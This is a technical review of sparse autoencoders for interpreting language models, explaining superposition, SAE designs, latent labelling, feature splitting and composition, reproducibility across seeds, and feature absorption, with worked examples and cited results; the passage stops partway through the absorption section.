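# Sparse autoencoder features in language models: splitting, absorption, relations and codebooks

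## What a sparse autoencoder does and what its features are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because the individual numbers inside a language model seldom mean anything on their own. They hope that each direction in the dictionary stands for one thing a person can name, such as legal vocabulary or the letter W at the start of a word. Researchers began applying SAEs in their present form to language models in 2023, and they still disagree about the extent to which the directions correspond to such nameable things.

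### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of n numbers that can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Most SAE studies take their activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. n is 512 in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models used in the first experiments.

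The individual numbers in an activation vector mostly don't correspond to single concepts. Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, and there is no reason to expect the individual axes of the residual stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction. If feature i has direction d_i and is present with strength x_i, the activation is the sum of all the x_i d_i. The best-known evidence for this hypothesis comes from earlier work on word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

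A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles. In superposition, a network represents more features than that, so their directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

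In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart, so the features interfere with one another. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the activation's projections onto the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero removes the false readings and leaves 0.69 for feature 1. This doesn't work when features 1 and 3 are present together, each with strength 1. Their directions add up to 0.62 times direction 2, so the activation is the same as if feature 2 alone were present with strength 0.62. The activation vector alone can't distinguish the two cases, and choosing the sparser explanation gives the wrong answer when features 1 and 3 are the ones present.

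Two dimensions are an extreme case. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a real model can hold far more features than it has dimensions if few are active at once. It may still leave some out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyzes a similar toy model and describes a regime in which directions already overlap but some features are not represented, so no decomposition method could find them.

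### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If each activation is a sum of a few unknown directions, recovering them is a case of sparse dictionary learning, a problem that long predates language models. An SAE attacks it with two equations. For an activation a,

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is a list of M numbers, one for each latent (unit of the dictionary). M is the width, and it is much larger than n. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. The second equation reconstructs the activation as â from the remaining nonzero entries. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 as the typical range of widths, with under 1% of the latents active on a given input.

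Each latent therefore has two directions. Row i of W_enc is its encoder direction, which acts as a classifier that determines which tokens the latent fires on and how strongly. Column i of W_dec is its decoder direction, the vector the latent writes back when it fires. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) forced the two directions to be identical. Later SAEs commonly initialize them to be equal and let training change them separately, so a latent can write a direction that does not match the set of tokens it fires on. Feature absorption, the unexplained gaps in where general latents fire, depends on this freedom.

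Training leaves the language model untouched and adjusts only the SAE's weights, so as to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ S(f)

over a large sample of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error and S(f) is a penalty on activity, with λ setting the exchange rate between them. No labels enter anywhere.

The loss also doesn't reward a latent for being meaningful. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each one, which would reveal nothing of interest. Sparsity and low error are therefore imperfect proxies for interpretability. The reconstruction error is also substantial in practice. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text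 about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Three ways to enforce sparsity

Researchers want to keep down the number of latents active on a token, called L0. L0 changes in whole steps, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. The SAEs of 2023 used the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and replaced L0 with the L1 norm, the sum of all the activations, as the penalty S(f). L1 penalizes the strength of activations as well as their number. Suppose a feature is present with strength s, and one latent with a decoder direction of length 1 represents it with activation f. The loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2, so the activation is always lower than s. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction would halve the L1 penalty and change nothing else, so training holds the decoder directions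 to length 1 to prevent this.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language-model SAEs, drops the sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest latent values on each token and sets the others to zero, so the experimenter chooses L0 directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a full stop or a dense technical term.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) proposed JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold θ. The latent outputs zero below θ and passes its input through unchanged above it. Suppose a latent's input is 2.0 when its feature is present and 0.3, from interference, when it is absent. A plain ReLU fires in both cases. Lowering the bias by 0.5 stops the false firing but also reduces the true value to 1.5. A JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 outputs 2.0 and 0. The sparsity penalty is based on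 L0, the number of active latents, so each one adds λ to the loss whatever its strength. Both the output and the penalty jump at θ, so the method trains θ by estimating, from inputs close to it, how the average loss would change if θ moved. The threshold settles where a firing right at θ reduces the reconstruction error by λ on average.

On Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK autoencoders at equal sparsity, but human and automated raters found their latents about equally interpretable. Better activation functions therefore mainly improve reconstruction, and a researcher who cares about what the latents mean has less reason to prefer one over another.

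### Latents, features and labels

Bricken and others used "feature" both for the units of an SAE and for whatever the language model itself represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the units "latents", so that one can ask whether a given latent captures a feature. Using the same word for both tends to obscure that question.

There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three. "Any function of the input" is too loose, because it would count a mixture such as cat-plus-car as a feature just as readily as cat. "Any property that people understand" is too narrow, because a network may use properties that nobody has thought of yet. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. No list of a language model's true features exists, so researchers cannot check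 an SAE's dictionary against one.

Training gives each latent an index but no description. To describe a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly and look for what they share. When there are tens of thousands of latents, they have another language model read the passages and write a one-sentence description. In the version that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023, a model then uses the description to predict the latent's activations on other text, and the latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, Cunningham and colleagues reported scores of 0.55 for "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", 0.19 for "legal terms and court case references", and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject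 or object", which is no better than guessing.

Current practice is more careful. The procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten of the passages that activate the latent most strongly, plus five from each quarter of the latent's activation range. It then tests the description on passages where the latent is inactive, some chosen because a latent with a similar decoder direction is active there. However, Kim and colleagues point out that language models both write and grade the descriptions, and that people usually check only about a hundred latents by hand.

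There is a more basic limit, and two standard measures make it plain. Treat the latent as a detector for the concept in its label. Precision is the share of its firings on which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. If a text has 100 tokens that start with S, and a latent fires on 80 tokens of which 76 start with S, its precision is 0.95 and its recall 0.76. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), here 0.84, and is high only when both are. (Gao and colleagues use the same words for how well an explanation predicts a latent, which reverses the roles.)

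Top-activating passages include only passages on which the latent fired. They can reveal firings that do not fit the label, which bears on precision, but they cannot show cases that the latent missed. Adding random passages on which the latent was silent hardly helps when the concept is rare. If the concept occurs at one token in a thousand and the latent misses half of those, a sample of fifty silent tokens has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one miss. Cunningham and colleagues found such misses in one of the first latents that anyone described in detail. It fired only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, and other latents covered the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't".

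In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often a latent fails to fire on text similar to the passages that activate it. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. In an SAE of about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had label scores of 0.9 or better. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know which passages had activated the latent, rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate it as indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% of the passages that activated it. So most of the misses are real, but latents that miss at least half of the new passages look uncommon, at about 6% of the well-labelled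 latents tested.

That figure probably overstates how well the SAE does. Tian and colleagues' filters removed about four fifths of the latents they had sampled, including the rarest. The new passages are also based on the old ones rather than on the label. A latent that fires reliably on the apostrophe in "let's" and on no other would therefore get a perfect score, even though the label "apostrophes" would be wrong about most apostrophes.

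### Probes and ablation

Measuring recall for a concept requires labelled data, and the usual baseline is a linear probe, a linear classifier (typically logistic regression) trained on the model's activations. For example, a researcher might collect activations for thousands of tokens, label which tokens start with S, and fit the direction that best separates them from the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in linear form, and an SAE that lacks it has lost that information. However, training a probe requires choosing the concept in advance, whereas an SAE can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

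A k-sparse probe applies the same test to the dictionary, using only k latents. With k = 1, it measures how well the single best latent identifies tokens that start with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) trains an L1-penalized probe on all the latents and keeps the k with the largest weights. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples. A large jump in F1 from k = 1 to k = 2 suggests that two latents each capture part of the concept, as happens in feature splitting.

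Both kinds of probe show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers ablate a latent by setting it to zero, which amounts to subtracting f_i d_i from the activation. They then run the rest of the model and compare the outputs. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated their apostrophe latent, the model's prediction of the letter "s" fell the most, as expected after "let'". Because â never equals a exactly, replacing the activation with the reconstruction would itself change the output. Chanin and colleagues therefore add the reconstruction error back in, so that any change is due to removing the latent.

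### Where the method came from, and the public collections

The idea of rewriting dense vectors as sparse sums is older than large language models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces it through a decade of work on word embeddings. In one 2015 study, people correctly picked the odd word out of a group 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary embeddings and 71% of the time when they came from sparse ones. By 2021, Yun and colleagues had applied sparse coding to the layers of BERT, an early transformer. In the autumn of 2023, two groups trained SAEs on small generative models within weeks of each other. Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported their work in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The following year, Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about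 12 million ever fired, and OpenAI trained one on GPT-4.

Outside researchers could not build on SAEs for proprietary models, so most later findings rest on open collections. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, with more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0. Karvonen and colleagues added over 200 more, of seven designs, trained for comparison with one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), released in December, covers all sizes of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its technical paper, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), lists widths from 16,000 to a million and L0 values from 10 to 150.

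Researchers still use the older set. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the first Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, while *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the second Gemma Scope. The 2024 release has been especially useful for questions of detail because it includes SAEs of seven widths for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each width is double the last, from about 16,000 latents to about a million, and all the SAEs were trained on activations from the same place in the model.

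## How fine the features are: splitting, composition and the search for basic units

Some latents in a wide SAE respond to things that a narrower SAE missed, while others divide up a concept that the narrower SAE covered with a single latent. The granularity of the latents therefore depends partly on how many of them the researcher chooses to have before training. Some researchers hoped that the latents in a large enough dictionary would match the language model's own basic units. Researchers still dispute whether any such units exist for an SAE to find.

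### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a larger SAE has several more specific latents where a smaller SAE has one. Bricken and colleagues described an early case in 2023. Their smaller dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one that fired on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 that encoded ordinary text.

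Researchers also call it splitting when one SAE has several latents where they expected one. Chanin and colleagues found an example in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Two of its latents align with a linear probe for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an uppercase L, such as "LIFT" or "Louise".

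To detect such cases automatically, they count a split whenever adding one latent to a k-sparse probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. For L, F1 jumps when the probe goes from one latent to two, but for N it stays roughly flat. They chose the threshold after looking at individual cases, where clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

The test detects splits into sizeable parts but misses a latent that accounts for a single word. Suppose 90% of the tokens that start with L are lowercase, and one latent fires on exactly those. Its precision is 1 and its recall 0.9, so its F1 is 0.95. Adding a latent that fires on exactly the uppercase tokens raises F1 to 1, and this gain of 0.05 counts as a split. If the second latent covered less than about 6% of these tokens, the gain would fall below the threshold of 0.03 and the test would miss it.

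Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, splitting was more common at lower L0, as expected from the sparsity constraint. An SAE with one latent for "starts with L" and another for "uppercase" needs both to describe the start of "Louise", whereas an SAE with a latent for uppercase L needs only one.

A split like this one does little harm. Both latents are easy to find, and a probe on the two together recovers "starts with L". Someone studying capitalisation may even prefer the pair. The trouble starts when there are many parts and no general latent to lead a researcher to them. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, give the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation. To measure how the model represents punctuation, a researcher would have to know the full list of cases in advance. (Feature absorption is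 harder to notice, because a general latent does exist and seems to work.)

### Feature composition

Splitting divides one concept into narrower ones. In feature composition, one latent stands for a combination of features that can vary independently, such as "blue square". An example with two colours and two shapes shows why SAEs learn such latents.

Suppose the model represents a coloured shape as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, where all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. One possible dictionary has four atomic latents: red, blue, circle and square. It reconstructs a blue square with two active latents, each with strength 1. Another has four compound latents: red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square. The decoder direction of each compound latent is the sum of its colour and shape directions, divided by √2 to give it length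 1. This dictionary reconstructs the same blue square with one latent of strength √2.

Both dictionaries have four latents and reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly. The atomic dictionary has an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 2, while the compound one has an L0 of 1 and an L1 penalty of 1.41. The compound dictionary therefore has the lower loss under either penalty, even though colour and shape are independent in the data. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but its training similarly favours compound latents, because using one latent instead of two for the blue square leaves the other available to reduce the error on something else.

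The compound dictionary cannot represent blue without also representing a shape, because latent activations cannot be negative and any sum of its latents contains as much shape as colour. It also needs a latent for every combination that occurs. With m attributes of v values each, the atomic dictionary needs m × v latents, of which m are active, while the full compound dictionary needs v^m latents, of which one is active. Three colours and three shapes require six atomic latents or nine compound latents, and five attributes with ten values each require 50 or 100,000.

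A narrow SAE has too few latents to represent all those compounds, but it can still activate fewer latents per input by dedicating some to the most frequent combinations. A wider SAE can do this for more combinations, so adding width should produce more compound latents as well as reveal features that were missing before.

Splitting and composition overlap. Latent 7657 looks like half of a split if the concept of interest is "starts with L", but like a compound if "starts with L" and "uppercase" are separate features. Twenty-six letters and two cases can be covered by 28 atomic latents or 52 compound ones, and you can't tell from the list of latents alone whether the language model represents case as a separate attribute.

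### The argument against canonical units

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with enough latents might identify a set of "true features". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set out three requirements for such a set of units, which they call canonical: it must be unique (there are no equally good alternatives), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

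They argue that no SAE width gives a canonical set of latents. Small SAEs are incomplete, because larger ones contain latents that carry new information, while large SAEs are not atomic, because many of their latents combine latents from smaller SAEs. Changing the width improves one property but worsens the other.

That conclusion does not quite follow from its two premises. Small dictionaries could be incomplete and very large ones full of compounds, while some width in between is suitable. This possibility is ruled out only if compounds appear while larger SAEs are still finding new features. The evidence also comes from standard SAEs on two language models, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They argue against reaching such units by making SAEs larger, but do not rule out other methods.

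### Completeness: stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues studied what a larger SAE adds by moving latents from one SAE into another, which they call SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths that doubled from 768 to 98,304. Since an SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, they could add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and remeasure the reconstruction error.

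If adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one lowers the error, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper calls it a novel latent. If the error rises, the combined SAE is writing the same information twice. A latent of this kind, which the paper calls a reconstruction latent, has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE rather than be added alongside them. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper uses a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE.

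The SAE with 1,536 latents has 657 novel latents, meaning ones with no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. When the phrase appears, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The same pattern holds on average across all 657. Adding the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

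Leask and colleagues then converted each SAE into the next larger one step by step, from 768 latents up to 12,288. They first added the novel latents, which raised L0, and then swapped in the reconstruction latents, which lowered it on average. So the larger SAE describes much of the same information with fewer active latents, as the account of composition predicts. The effect of the swaps on error is less clear, because the paper's main text reports an improvement on average but a caption in its appendix says that error generally increased.

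Some reconstruction latents had several close counterparts in the smaller SAE, which suggests that they combine those counterparts. Ordinary splitting would give each reconstruction latent only one parent. Novel and reconstruction latents also appeared together at every step. The argument depends on this overlap, which holds at least up to 12,288 latents.

The results were similar for Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, although the similarity that separated the two kinds of latent was 0.4 instead of 0.7. The evidence for incompleteness is strongest for small dictionaries. It is also least surprising there, because GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so an SAE with 768 latents has no more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. Error was still falling at the top of the range, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. However, this doesn't show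 that features are still missing, because a compound latent can also reduce error by replacing several active latents, which allows another latent to be active.

### Atomicity: taking latents apart with meta-SAEs

The evidence that SAE features are not atomic comes from meta-SAEs. A meta-SAE breaks each decoder direction of another SAE into a small number of more basic directions, called meta-latents. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. An average of four meta-latents were active for each decoder direction.

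A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby had meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. A latent for the Android operating system had meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

Leask and colleagues checked the decompositions in two ways. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They also compared the meta-latents with the latents of ordinary SAEs and found close matches in an SAE with 3,072 latents. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of its nearest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the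 meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. The second check is more informative because the smaller SAE learned its directions from the model's activations, without access to the larger SAE.

Together, the meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the unexplained variance may come from the small training set, since a meta-SAE has only one training example per SAE latent. The Einstein latent may also have a part of its own that no list of attributes covers.

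Even an exact decomposition would not show whether the language model uses the parts. Two accounts of the Einstein latent fit the evidence. GPT-2 may represent "scientist", "German" and "famous" separately whenever Einstein is mentioned, with later layers reading each one, and the SAE may have merged them to use fewer active latents. Or GPT-2 may have a single direction for Einstein that later layers read as a whole. That direction would lie close to the directions for scientists and Germans because similar things tend to have similar representations. On both accounts, the decoder direction breaks down into parts with sensible names, and GPT-4o-mini would do well on the quiz.

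An intervention could distinguish between the two accounts. If the parts have separate effects, removing only the "German" component from what the Einstein latent writes should damage the model's predictions about his nationality more than its predictions about physics. Leask and colleagues did not test the meta-latents by intervening on the model, but Chanin and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a latent that fires on the word "short". Ablating the latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but the effect disappeared once they had removed the latent's component along the "starts with S" probe. So the model used that component, though the experiment tested only one component of one latent.

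Einstein is also an awkward example of composition, because text about Einstein is always about a scientist, while blue things need not be square. If an "Einstein" latent contains the "scientist" direction, then a child feature is carrying its parent's direction, which is closer to absorption than to the example of colours and shapes.

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) turned the idea into a training method. It trains a small meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and adds a penalty whenever the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct the main SAE's decoder directions. On layer 20 of GPT-2 large, this reduced the average strength of the φ coefficient, a correlation between two on-or-off variables, by 7.5%. Replacing the activations with the SAE's output raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. The improvement is modest, and latents that are harder to break down may still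 not match what the model uses.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE's width to suit the task, and their own test results fit that advice. If wider SAEs were approaching the model's basic units, their best single latent should classify known concepts more accurately. But accuracy showed no consistent trend with width across eight datasets, including ones on the sentiment of product reviews and the language of a text.

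### Uniqueness: what changes with the random seed

Leask and colleagues presented the least evidence on uniqueness, but what they had supported it. Between two GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a similarity above 0.7. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that training runs at layers 2, 6 and 10 gave much the same results with two different random seeds (the numbers that fix an SAE's starting weights and other random choices).

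Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a very different result with newer SAEs. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately) in Pythia 160M. Both SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize their average similarity. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

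Only 42% of the latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but greater width reduced it. If larger SAEs were gradually uncovering a set of true features, the overlap should increase with width.

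Many of the unshared latents still had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but its nearest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss nameable latents that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between SAEs in that collection may overstate how reproducible the latents are.

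Part of the conflict with the earlier results comes from the type of SAE. The SAEs that agreed well used ReLU with an L1 penalty and had fewer latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAE types on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they counted how many other runs contained a match, meaning a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The table gives the share of latents that had such a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and the share that had one in at most 5%.

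| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAE that reconstructs worst is the most reproducible, so choosing an SAE for its low error may mean less agreement between runs. More training does not eliminate the problem, since the share of TopK latents that almost never reappear in other runs levelled off at about 8%, even after ten billion tokens.

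### How much agreement is possible

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs need not be unstable. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, and the matched decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.80. Closely matched latents also tended to have descriptions that meant the same thing. A language model rated the similarity of the descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for the closest group of pairs and 1.7 for the most distant.

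This figure conflicts with Paulo and Belrose's result less than it seems to. An average similarity of 0.80 can include many poor matches, and Paulo and Belrose also required agreement in the encoder and used SAEs with twice as many latents. Song and colleagues tried a range of training settings and kept those that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical result. In their comparison, TopK was among the most consistent types and ReLU did worse, the reverse of what both other groups found. They attribute ReLU's low score to its many rarely active latents. The ranking of types therefore seems to depend on how researchers tune the SAEs and measure agreement.

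Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect dictionaries to agree. By a theorem from sparse dictionary learning, two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both reconstruct the data perfectly with k active latents, the data contain enough combinations of features, and both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition. This condition requires that no two different codes with at most k active latents produce the same activation. The pentagon of five features fails it because features 1 and 3 together can produce the same activation as feature 2.

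Real SAEs do not meet these requirements. They leave a substantial reconstruction error, and the theorem's guarantee needs k × C(M, k)² examples, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of M. That is 940,800 examples for 16 latents with three active, and more than 10^360 for 16,384 latents with 64 active. Fewer examples are sometimes enough. In a synthetic test with 16 features, TopK recovered them almost perfectly (an average similarity of 0.97) from 50,000 examples. The theorem shows how sparsity can make a dictionary unique, but it gives little reason to expect that any particular SAE's dictionary is unique.

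Their other synthetic tests are more useful for interpreting disagreement between runs, because the true features are known. With 160 latents for 80 features, the latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The spare latents allow several good versions of the same feature, and each run learns a different selection. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60, because the SAE had to leave most features out. Low agreement between runs can therefore mean that the dictionary is too large or too small, and it implies that the SAE has failed to find the features only when the dictionary is too small.

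On Pythia, latents that fired more often also matched more closely across training runs. The average similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. Common features are therefore fairly reproducible, and checking a second training run is more important for rare ones.

### Different directions in the same space

Gerasimov and colleagues studied the latents that fail to reappear, using 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. The unstable latents, which reappear in at most 5% of the other runs, fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Many unstable latents respond to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% and 32%, respectively.

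Unstable latents also matter less for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues randomly removed latents from both the stable and unstable groups, taking four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower frequency. Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more. Two SAEs can therefore differ in many of their latents and still share most of what is important for prediction.

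The unstable latents still have some structure. Their decoder directions occupy fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and much the same subspace turns up in every run. One explanation is that each SAE describes this subspace with a different set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a synthetic test, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 others all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the SAEs located the plane approximately.

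The plane is a much more extreme case than GPT-2, where the unstable latents occupy the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Agreement between two runs on a region that large is less remarkable. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their synthetic test shows a possible mechanism but does not prove that it accounts for every unstable latent.

They also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Few of those latents reappeared across seeds, yet language models could still write descriptions of them that scored well. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a problem that could not be seen from the description scores. This is also a reason to be cautious about the nameable parts that meta-SAEs find, because a plausible name is weak evidence that a direction is a unit of the model.

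In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) question whether a unit should be a single direction. Some concepts vary continuously, and a language model may represent them along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found such shapes for temperature, age, colour and the days of the week. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to the centre of the "Thursday" tokens changed the model's output smoothly, so the positions in between affect its behaviour.

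An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. A few latents can span the space that contains the curve, all active at once in varying proportions. Or many latents can each cover a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs usually do some of both, so the latents for one concept are scattered and partly redundant.

If a concept has this form, splitting has no natural end. Five latents or fifty could divide the range of temperatures, and neither number would be more correct. Two training runs could put the boundaries in different places and reconstruct the activations equally well. On this view, the curve would be the basic unit, and the latents would be pieces of it whose size depends on the SAE's width and sparsity.

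This would explain both splitting and instability, but the evidence so far is indirect. Bhalla and colleagues show that curved representations exist and that SAEs break them up, and they infer that this could explain why dictionaries differ between seeds. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues describe respond mostly to punctuation and word fragments, which, unlike temperature, have no obvious continuous scale.

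## Feature absorption and why sparse training rewards it

In feature absorption, a latent seems to track a general concept but fails to fire on some cases of it, because a more specific latent carries the concept's direction there. The general latent's label therefore looks accurate but is not. Feature splitting may also leave a researcher with narrower latents than they wanted, but those latents can still have accurate labels. Chanin and colleagues described absorption in 2024 and traced it to the sparsity pressure in SAE training.

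### What the encoder and the decoder learn

Suppose a language model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", and that its activation on the token "short" contains both. An SAE with one latent per feature needs two active latents for this token. It needs only one if it learns this pair instead:

| Latent | Encoder (when it fires) | Decoder (what it writes) |
|---|---|---|
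| General | The token starts with S and is not "short" | "starts with S" |
| Specific | The token is "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

Absorption leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The general latent still writes the "starts with S" direction when it fires, but it doesn't fire on "short". The specific latent writes that direction there instead, so it writes more than its label suggests. Inspecting the passages that activate each latent doesn't reveal the problem, because every passage for the general latent contains a word that starts with S, and every passage for the specific one contains "short".

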